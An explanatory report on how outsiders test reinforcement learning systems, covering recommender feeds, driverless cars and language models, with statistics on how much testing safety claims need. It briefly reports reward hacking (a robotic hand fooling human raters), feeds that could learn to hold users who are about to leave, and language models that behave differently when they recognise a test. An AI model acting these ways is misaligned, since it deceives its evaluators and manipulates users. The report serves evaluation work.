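# Independent testing of reinforcement learning systems: methods, access and limits

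## What reinforcement learning systems are, and who tests them from outside

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions, receiving a score for the results and adjusting what it does next. Of the other main branches, unsupervised learning groups or summarises data, and supervised learning predicts a label for each example, such as how long a given person will watch a given video. Companies use RL to train driverless cars, language models and some of the feeds that choose what people watch. Much of the published evidence about how these products behave comes from the companies that build them. External evaluators, meaning people or bodies outside the developer who test a system and reach their own conclusions, usually have far less information than the developer.

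### The parts of an RL system

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. The app plays a clip when the user opens it, and starts another when the user swipes to skip or watches to the end. The app's choice of the next clip is the *action*. It bases that choice on the clips this user has watched and skipped. This record serves as the *state*, though strictly it is only the observable part of the state, since the app cannot observe the user's mood. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action.

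An engineer could write the policy by hand, with a rule such as showing recent clips on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the user may tire of the topic, and that the app never learns about topics it has not shown. With RL, the engineer instead specifies a *reward*, the score that training pushes the policy to increase. Total watch time is a natural choice. The algorithm recommends clips, records the minutes watched and shifts the policy towards choices that led to more viewing. It also has to balance recommending clips that it expects to do well against trying clips whose appeal it does not yet know, which is called the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

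The *time horizon* is how far ahead rewards count. In the usual formulation, training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected sum

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. Suppose clip A holds a user for 60 seconds, after which they close the app, while clip B holds them for 40 seconds and leads to two more clips of 40 seconds each. With γ = 0, A wins by 60 to 40. With γ = 0.9, B earns 40 + 36 + 32.4 = 108.4 and wins easily.

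*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for recommenders to account for users' long-term responses, at a time when most practical recommenders considered only the immediate response. Planning for the long term does not always benefit the user. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a recommender with a long horizon could learn to detect when people are about to leave and intervene, which blurs the line between content that users value and content that merely keeps them there.

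The same terms carry over to other products, roughly as follows.

| | Video app | Driverless car | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Clips watched and skipped | Position and speed of the car and of nearby road users | The conversation so far |
| Action | The next clip | Steering and acceleration | The next piece of text |
| Possible reward | Watch time | Progress without collisions or harsh braking | A score from a rating model or an automatic check |
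| Horizon | One clip, a session or longer | A few seconds up to a whole trip | One answer or a long task |

A reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the designers want, and a policy can earn it in ways they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand whose attempts to grasp an object were rated by people looking at two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, because from that angle this looked the same as reaching for it.

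### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A company can stop a system's learning before release. In offline RL, engineers train a policy on one batch of past data, with no further trial and error. If the company then releases that policy unchanged, today's test results will still apply to the version people use next month. But an online system constantly updates its policy using data from its own operation, so test results can go out of date within hours.

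Most products that companies have documented fall between these extremes. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube ranking system that engineers continuously train on the past few days of user activity. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, retrains its driving models and releases a new version only after a safety check.

A system's behaviour can change even when its model weights are fixed. In *CORAL*, Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Meta put a language-model agent in charge of tuning a live recommender. Before each decision, the agent receives the measured effects of its earlier ones. Its decisions improve as this loop repeats, although its parameters never change.

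### Where companies have documented RL

The clearest account of RL in driverless cars is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025. Waymo trains its driving model with RL inside a simulator, where the model receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, judges the quality of the driving and also flags poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo generates better alternatives to those episodes, adds them to the training data and tests the result in simulation. Because the full-size models are too large to run in a car, the company trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate onboard layer checks each path the driving model proposes. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that this layer also uses RL techniques. Neither post gives the reward function.

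For language models, Casper and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. People compare or rate a model's outputs. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. By 2023 this method was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Developers have since added RL on tasks that a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing code that must pass a set of tests. An automatic check avoids human raters' blind spots but rewards only what it covers.

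YouTube has the longest record of using reinforcement learning in feeds. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to choose among millions of videos and tested it in live experiments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this policy was one of many components that nominated videos, and a separate model scored the nominations. Ie and colleagues then tested their longer-horizon method on the YouTube home page and found higher engagement than with a short-horizon version.

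Wu and colleagues went further and put RL in charge of the ranking score. Their system launched on YouTube's watch page and later on the home page and Shorts. When only one objective counts, it orders videos by

[p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × lift,

where p(click) and p(leave) are the chances that a user who looks at the video clicks on it or abandons the page, and lift is the future reward expected after a click minus the future reward expected if the user leaves. In a live comparison the first version beat the old hand-designed formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the click-or-leave term gained a further 0.66%. An outside team would need an enormous sample to detect differences of that size.

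More recently, *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that an RL model ranks videos on the watch page. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has published similar accounts. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes an RL-trained system that handled about a quarter of requests to the company's main apps. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender, trained partly with RL, that serves more than 400 million people a day.

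Employees of the companies wrote nearly all of these papers and chose the measures of success. The papers are good evidence that a named component used RL when they were written, but much weaker evidence of what a user's feed runs on today.

### Feeds that nobody outside can identify as RL

When a company has published nothing about how its feed works, an outsider often cannot tell whether it uses RL. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an academic audit, had only black-box access, which meant adding videos to an account's history and seeing which recommendations then appeared on its home page. Recommendations alone rarely show whether a feed uses RL. A feed that shows more cookery videos after someone watches one may be running an RL policy, but it could equally be combining a supervised model that predicts watch time with a hand-written sorting rule.

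Gilbert and colleagues argue that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a company that keeps retraining an ordinary prediction model on users' responses has built something with the structure of RL. In their example, a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail at first predicts clicks well. The recommender promotes such videos, makers of poor videos add celebrity faces, and the faces become less predictive. The company retrains on the new data and the cycle starts again. In RL terms, the state is the current population of users and videos, the action is the model the company releases, and the policy is the company's procedure for updating it. The reward is the new model's accuracy on the population its release has changed. The white paper uses "human-driven RL" for the wider pattern in which people and software together try versions and keep what works.

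Gilbert and colleagues base this argument on the structure of the systems and measured nothing. They also concede that the retraining set-up looks only one step ahead, so it lacks the long-range planning that makes RL on human behaviour worrying. How much this difference matters depends on how the company chooses between versions of the model. If engineers keep whichever version raises engagement over several months, their selection adds the long horizon that the model itself lacks. Wang and colleagues have automated much of that process at YouTube. Language-model agents there propose changes to the ranking model, including to its reward, and other agents select which changes to try on live traffic and track the effect on the company's main business measures. People supply the initial idea and review the final results. An evaluator therefore has good reason to expect feedback between a feed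 and its users whether or not anyone has confirmed that the feed uses RL.

### Why such systems are hard to test

The policy shapes the data that it later learns from. Chen and colleagues note that YouTube's logs contain responses only to videos that earlier versions of the recommender showed. They correct for this by reweighting the records. If the old policy showed a video to one in a hundred users of a certain kind and the new policy would show it to one in ten, each recorded showing counts ten times. The method needs the old policy's probabilities, which the team had to estimate because several systems had contributed to the log and many were outside the team's control. If the old policy never showed a video, there is no record to reweight. An outsider normally has neither the log nor the probabilities.

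The loop also includes people whom the system does not model. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news recommender that rewards clicks, which leads editors to write more sensational headlines. A test on a fixed set of articles would miss that change.

Companies seldom disclose the reward in full. Wang and colleagues print the reward formula for YouTube's watch page before and after their agents rewrote it, but they mask its contents. A sum of "factorA" and "factorB", multiplied by "exprC", gains a new factor. Readers learn little except that the new factor reflects whether a user is actively engaging with the site. At Kuaishou, the OneRec Team counts hundreds of competing goals. Without knowing the reward, an evaluator who finds a feed full of distressing clips cannot tell whether the policy is failing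 at its task or succeeding at a badly chosen one. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers publish "Reward Reports" to record such choices.

Versions also change quickly, and several can run at once. With the automated process at YouTube, the number of experiments rose from between one and ten a week to around a hundred. Wu and colleagues trained production and experimental models side by side, each on a small slice of traffic, so two people using the same app may encounter different policies.

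Even auditors with a legal mandate struggle to test these systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round. The accounting firm KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's user controls altered its recommendations throughout the audit period, but reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender.

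### Who the external evaluators are

Academic researchers do much of the outside testing of feeds. For example, *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses RL to choose likes and other interactions that steer TikTok's feed towards chosen topics. Non-profit organisations such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test what language models can do. In road safety, insurers fund their own research bodies, such as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States. Civil society organisations often notice harms that a system's own measurements miss, and Gilbert and colleagues think these organisations are better placed than regulators to see how a system affects particular groups of people. Commercial audit firms carry out the audits that European law requires.

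All these testers can come to depend on the developer, in different ways. A commercial auditor takes its fee from the platform it audits. Solarova and colleagues discuss the danger of "audit capture", in which financial or structural dependence biases the result. A non-profit or government institute may take no money from a developer but still need its permission to test a model before release. Insurers' researchers have their own funds but may need an operator's figures for miles driven. Academics who work without permission remain free to publish but see very little.

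It is harder to spot when an audit depends on the company's own information. European law bars platforms from showing profile-based advertising to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age users had stated. Solarova and colleagues also cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be judging the platform by information the platform had got wrong.

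The audit reports also suggest that auditors who are candid about the limits of their work reach less favourable conclusions. KPMG admitted what it could not assess and reached negative conclusions on TikTok. EY, which audited YouTube, said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", gave no accuracy figures and reached a positive conclusion. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a general rule, and Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions. Still, an auditor who hopes to keep a client could conclude that it is safer not to admit such limits.

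### What evaluators try to establish

Some outside studies try to measure how a system affects people. For example, the *causal effect* of a feed on sleep is the difference between how much its users sleep and how much the same people would have slept without it, or with another version. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at one time, so every study needs a substitute for the missing one.

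*Confounding* occurs when a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. People who sleep badly may open the app more at night, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would make the app appear to cause sleeplessness that came first. RL feeds produce confounding by design, because the policy picks clips based on a user's history, which also helps predict how the user will later feel and behave.

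*Randomisation* removes the problem by assigning versions to participants by chance. With enough participants, the groups resemble one another on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. A later difference between them reflects either the assigned version or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Randomisation works less well when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome, which researchers call interference. Companies routinely collect randomised data, but outsiders seldom get data of that quality. Wu and colleagues' system, for example, occasionally promotes a random video to the top of the list, and the engineers check their model against responses to those videos because the policy did not choose them.

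Other studies measure how well a system performs. *Reliability* is how consistently a system works as intended across repeated runs, changed conditions and time. A driverless car has a reliability problem if it completes a difficult left turn on every dry day but hesitates dangerously in rain. So does a language model that answers the same question correctly only two times in three. A reliable system can still do harm if its consistent behavior is harmful.

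A *safety claim* states that a system causes harm no more often than a given rate, under given conditions. An example is "This car causes at most one serious injury per ten million miles on city streets within its service area." It specifies the harm, the rate and the conditions, so evidence could count against it. "This car is safe" is not a safety claim because it specifies none of these. Waymo releases a new version once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk", a standard that includes no number. To test it, an outsider would first have to decide what rate of which injuries is unreasonable, and then find enough miles of driving to measure that rate.

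## How much testing a safety claim needs

A driverless car that covers a million miles without seriously injuring anyone may still be dangerous. If its true rate were one serious injury per million miles, it would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. An evaluator can use a test record with no harm to calculate an upper limit on the rate of harm, and can also calculate how much testing a safety claim needs.

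### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

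If a chatbot gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 independent test conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous answers is about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations. By the same calculation, supporting a claim of at most one serious injury per ten million miles would take about 30 million miles of driving without one.

The 95% means that an evaluator who uses this method many times will set the limit too low in at most 5% of cases. It does not mean that this particular car's rate has a 95% chance of being under the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

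If the car fails once during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises from 30 million miles to 47 million. After a second failure, the 3 becomes 6.3 and the distance 63 million miles. The evaluator has to set the rule for passing before the test starts, because anyone who keeps extending a test until the car passes will approve bad cars more than 5% of the time.

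### The driving case

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to American roads. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove safety on this measure by test-driving before release.

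Waymo has since driven about that far, but mostly as a commercial service. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to a Chinese news brief, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo's cars drive around 50 million miles a quarter, about nine times as many as RAND's imaginary fleet would.

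This mileage does not yet show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. To show this, the 275 million miles would have to be free of deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately from those that cause serious injury. Its figures imply about three crashes in the combined group. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

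The national death rate is a rough benchmark. It covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, and it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Also, when two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against the miles driven by both cars, while an operator counts it against the miles driven by its own car alone. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, by Waymo's figures, so a comparable human rate would be higher, and an operator would need fewer miles to show that its cars match it.

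Evaluators need much less testing to reach conclusions about more common harms. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety needed only about 50 million miles to find that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

### Proving a modest improvement

The zero-failure test works well for cars that almost never fail. But a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9% chance of none, so it would usually fail the test despite being safer than human drivers.

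Evaluators therefore have to let deaths occur and compare the count with the number expected from human drivers. Write λ₀ for the human rate and λ₁ for the fleet's. Over n miles the expected gap between the two counts is (λ₀ − λ₁)n, while the fleet's own count varies by chance by about √(λ₁n). The gap grows in proportion to the miles and the chance variation only with their square root, so with enough driving the gap stands out. The number of miles needed is

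n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a fleet that is no better than humans to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that is better an 80% chance of passing, known as 80% power. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes about 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. Without the 0.842, the requirement drops to 5 billion miles, but a better fleet has only an even chance of passing.

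Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, with these results at 95% confidence.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
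| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Because the formula squares the gap, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. Proving a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give them a better than 80% chance of passing an exact version of the test. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, but would need more than fifty years to reach 11 billion.

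A regulator could also use an easier standard, the non-inferiority test that Kalra and Paddock mention, which requires showing only that the new cars are no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If the regulator accepted a death rate up to 10% above the human rate, and the fleet's true rate were 20% below the human rate, the requirement would fall from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. All these figures treat the human rate as exactly known, but it is an estimate and keeps changing, so the real requirements are higher.

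### Independent trials in the conditions of use

The formulas assume that each mile is an independent trial. Cars running the same policy violate this assumption, because if one mishandles a scene, the others are likely to mishandle it too. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Five cars had driven past closure signs in Phoenix on a single day in April. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

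A record with no failures is weaker evidence for the same reason. A fleet might make 1,000 trips past 50 sets of roadworks, 20 at each, without failing. If the trips were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3% per trip. If every car responds to a given site in the same way, the evaluator has in effect run only 50 trials, and the limit is 6%. The correct limit usually lies between the two, because light and traffic change from one trip to the next.

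The trials must also take place under the conditions the claim covers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these conditions are part of the claim, so extending a conclusion beyond them takes new evidence. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Even a large number of crash-free miles in city traffic would reveal little about how the cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

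The mix of test conditions also matters. A car might cause one injury per ten million miles on city streets and ten over the same distance on freeways. A test with 2% of its miles on freeways would then show about 1.2 injuries per ten million miles, but a service with 20% of its miles there would cause 2.8. With language models, a further problem is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

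Evaluators can avoid misleading averages by analysing each condition separately, but they then have fewer miles of data for each one. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the local human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also reports none, 67 million miles lower the limit to 0.045, below the human rate of 0.15.

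### What an update does to the evidence

The RAND calculation also assumes what Lorenzo Strigini calls "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Driverless cars do not meet this condition. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

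On the strictest view, each software update resets the mile count to zero. If one version drove all 50 million miles in a quarter without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for over 16 months, and it could not fix any faults it found during that time.

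Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. The company argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that recent versions account for most of the total because the fleet has grown. It also points out that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a sound way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far. But the result is an average over past versions, and it describes the current one only if the latest updates have not made the driving much worse.

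An evaluator can make that condition explicit. Assume that the new version fails at most k times as often as the old one. If the old version drove n₀ miles and the new one n₁, all without failure, the upper limit on the new version's rate is

3 / (n₁ + n₀/k),

so each old mile counts as 1/k of a new one. With 250 million old miles, 25 million new ones and k = 2, the limit is 2 deaths per 100 million miles. With k = 10 it is 6. The value of k has to come from knowledge of what changed and from tests that compare the two versions directly. A small k is easy to defend if engineers only corrected a speed limit on a map. It is much harder to defend after they retrain a driving model, because adjusting the model's weights to improve one manoeuvre can alter others.

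Insurers have to put a price on such uncertainty. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats every release as a sudden change in risk and proposes a statistical model in which evidence from other versions and cities counts in part. In its simplest form, which compares cities, the weight on a city's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

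where N is the number of crashes there and τ measures how much crash rates differ between cities. The rest of the weight goes to the average across all cities. If τ is 0.5, a city with four crashes gets a weight of one half, and a city with a hundred gets 0.96. Jang applied the approach to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so each estimate drew more on the pooled data than on the city's own record. For deaths, which are far rarer, nearly all the weight would fall on the pooled average. The estimate would then rest on the assumption that the new version resembles the old ones.

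Evidence can also concern the company's procedure for approving updates. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before releasing safety-relevant software or entering a new area. An outsider could treat each release as a trial of that procedure. If 30 releases in a row had not made the driving worse, the zero-failure bound would put the chance of a harmful release at 10% or less. But the outsider would still need enough data on each release to know that it had done no harm.

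Evaluators should treat failures differently from clean miles, because an update may not remove them. After the incidents in the spring, Waymo restricted its freeway driving and made changes, then gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. Sataua reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. An evaluator should keep counting a known failure against later versions until tests aimed at that failure show it is gone.

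### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The basic method, importance sampling, is the reweighting that YouTube's engineers applied to their logs. For a sequence of actions, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of each action by the old policy's and multiplies these ratios together. With n logged sequences, the estimate is

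V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)].

Here Gᵢ is the result of sequence i, such as its total reward or whether it crashed (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise), and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The evaluator does not need to know how the traffic or the user responds to each action, because the probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

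The estimate is correct on average if the log includes everything the old policy based its choices on, and if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

Even when both conditions hold, long sequences make the estimate unreliable. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first 80% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 or by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. These factors average to 1, but their squares average to (2.56 + 0.16)/2 = 1.36, so the variance of the weight after H steps is 1.36^H − 1. N records are then equivalent to roughly N/1.36^H direct trials of the new policy.

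| Steps (H) | Variance of the weight | Rough worth of 10,000 logged sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 7,353 |
| 10 | 21 | 462 |
| 20 | 468 | 21 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | Less than 1 |

A car that made ten such choices a second would reach 50 steps in five seconds. Evaluators can cap the largest weights or fill gaps with a model that predicts outcomes, but both can bias the estimate. The method also works poorly for very rare harms. If the log contains no crashes, every Gᵢ is zero, so the estimated crash rate is zero for any new policy, however reckless.

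### Searching for failures

Evaluators can find rare failures with fewer tests by focusing on the situations likely to cause them. Suppose a car drives well except when a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus at dusk. This happens once in 100,000 trips, and the car hits the pedestrian one time in five. To see one collision, an evaluator would need, on average, 500,000 ordinary trips but only five simulations of the bus scene.

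The 20% failure rate in those tests is obviously not the rate on the road. To recover the road rate, the evaluator weights each failure by how common its scene is in real use compared with how common it was in the test:

rate = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability of scene xᵢ in ordinary use, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. If half of 1,000 tests use the bus scene, about 100 will end in a collision. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and the formula gives 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two per million trips. Ordinary driving would take about 50 million trips to produce as many collisions.

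This estimate covers only the danger the evaluator thought to test. The other 500 tests, drawn from ordinary trips, found no failures, so the zero-failure bound limits the rate of all other failures to 0.6%, or 6,000 per million trips. A targeted search can prove that a fault exists, but it gives little assurance about situations it did not reach.

Reweighting also fails if the evaluator does not know q. Many search programs adjust the pedestrian's speed and timing after each test until the car fails. The number of failures they find depends on how long the program ran and how well it searched, so finding 40 failures in one car and 10 in another does not show that the first is four times as dangerous. The evaluator can use such a program to find a dangerous type of scene and then test a new random sample of scenes of that type.

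The real-world frequency p has to come from data outside the test, often the operator's own driving records. If pedestrians actually step out from behind buses at dusk once in 20,000 trips, the true rate is ten collisions per million trips, and more simulations would not reveal the error in the estimate of p.

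## Controlled tests of a policy in simulation, in games and on a test track

In a controlled test, the evaluator chooses the situations a policy faces and can repeat them as often as time and money allow. A simulator can reset before every trial, which makes the trials independent, as the formulas for failure rates assume. But the evaluator also has to show that the policy would behave the same way outside the test.

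### Accepting or rejecting a black-box policy

A company that buys an RL policy may receive only a program or an online service that takes observations and returns actions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for such buyers. The team, from IIT Madras and Ericsson's research arm in India, has mobile networks in mind, where operators buy control software from several vendors who keep their methods secret.

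The buyer first defines the goal of the task, a penalty for unsafe behaviour and a maximum total penalty for one episode (one complete run of the task). An episode fails if the policy misses the goal or exceeds the maximum penalty. Because missing the goal counts as a failure, a policy can't earn a perfect safety score by ending every episode immediately. The evaluator runs the policy without disturbance and calculates an upper confidence limit on its failure rate. In the published tests, a policy passes if that limit is no higher than 5%, at 90% confidence. The evaluator then adds noise to the observations and actions, and repeats the test at each combination of noise levels. The combinations at which the policy still passes form its operational design domain, the conditions in which the buyer can rely on it.

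GS and colleagues tried this on three tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robots. In SafetyAntVelocity, a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCarGoal, a simple robot and a wheeled one must reach targets while avoiding hazards. For each task, the team trained one policy with each of four RL algorithms. Two of these, PPO and TRPO, optimise only reward, and the other two are "Lagrangian" versions that add a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The team then ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in every setting.

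Only two of the twelve policies passed when tested without noise. The TRPO policy for the four-legged robot missed its goal in 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety budget in 99.8%. The Lagrangian TRPO policy for the same robot failed in 0.8% of episodes and passed. For the wheeled robot, the Lagrangian TRPO policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, which is below the threshold, but it did not pass because the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.1%. That limit is corrected for testing at nine noise settings, which gives a policy nine chances to pass by luck. Without the correction, the limit would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

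Noisy observations increased failures far more than noisy actions did. The best policy for the simple robot failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, 3.0% with the higher level of action noise, and 68% with the same level of observation noise.

The pipeline also calculates a guaranteed minimum for the average reward, but here it gave the buyer almost no information. With light action noise, the same policy earned an average of about 22 per episode, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. The formula uses only the range of possible rewards, and the published figures imply a range of 20,000. The other policies for that robot, good and bad, received similar guarantees.

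GS and colleagues trained all the policies themselves, so their experiments show that the procedure can catch unsafe policies but do not certify any product. A network operator testing a vendor's service would need a simulator that resembles its own network, and some assurance that the vendor will not change the policy behind the service after the test. It would also have to set stricter limits for anything dangerous. The 5% standard can be met with 45 episodes without a failure, but a limit of one failure in a million would require 2.3 million such episodes. The safety budget matters just as much. The test allowed the Lagrangian policies a cost of 100 per episode, four times the limit they had trained towards.

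### A driving test in two parts

Researchers at the University of Michigan have built a more realistic test for driverless cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) and apply it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Part II* (2026). An earlier version with the same main title (2025) lists the US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation as funders.

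Liu and colleagues describe Autoware as a set of separate modules for jobs such as perception, trajectory prediction and planning, and never mention using RL to train it. Autoware's results are therefore not evidence about RL policies. The method is still relevant because it evaluates a car by its behaviour in traffic and would work the same way on a car with an RL policy.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving-licence exam. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across oncoming traffic. Each cut-in case is defined by the gap between the cars and their difference in speed when the other car starts to move across. The team used 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset to find which combinations occur. It graded the cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in the same situation. It left out cases that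 need almost no response and cases in which a crash is unavoidable, then sampled most heavily from the hardest of the rest. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides once.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, including following another car, stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk and obeying traffic lights. The eight failures varied greatly in seriousness. In these deliberately hard cases, Autoware crashed in 79% of attempts when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in under 3% of unprotected left turns. Even when it passed, Autoware did not always drive well. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, which could cause a following car to rear-end it.

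Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence in a pass. They assume that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones, and that the range of similar cases is smaller when the case is harder. In the cut-in example they assume no hidden failures within that range, so the 95% mostly measures how much of the space of cases the test covers, unlike the confidence in a zero-failure bound. Software can break this assumption by failing only in very specific circumstances, as Autoware did in the second part of the assessment.

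That second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The team simulated the streets of Mcity, the university's test site, with six signalled intersections and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers occasionally overlooked a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted how often they did this until the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, with a similar mix of crash types.

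As in other targeted searches for rare failures, the program makes dangerous moments more common and reweights the crashes afterwards. At each step, for every manoeuvre a nearby car might make next, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make that manoeuvre by the probability that it would cause a crash with the tested car. The evaluator cannot see the tested car's workings, so the program estimates the second probability using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. It then picks the most threatening car and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the others drive normally.

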